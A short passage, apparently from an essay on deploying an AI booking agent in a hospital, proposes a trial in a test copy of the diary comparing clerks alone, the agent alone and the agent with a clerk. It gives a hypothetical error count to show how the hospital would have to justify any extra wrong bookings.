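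The hospital could meet the demand for evidence by running a trial in a test copy of the diary. It would give the same requests to the agent alone, the agent with a clerk, and clerks alone, then publish the errors, delays and costs of each. If clerks alone made 130 errors and the agent with a clerk made 158, the hospital would have to show that the time saved was worth 28 more wrong bookings, or leave the work with the clerks.
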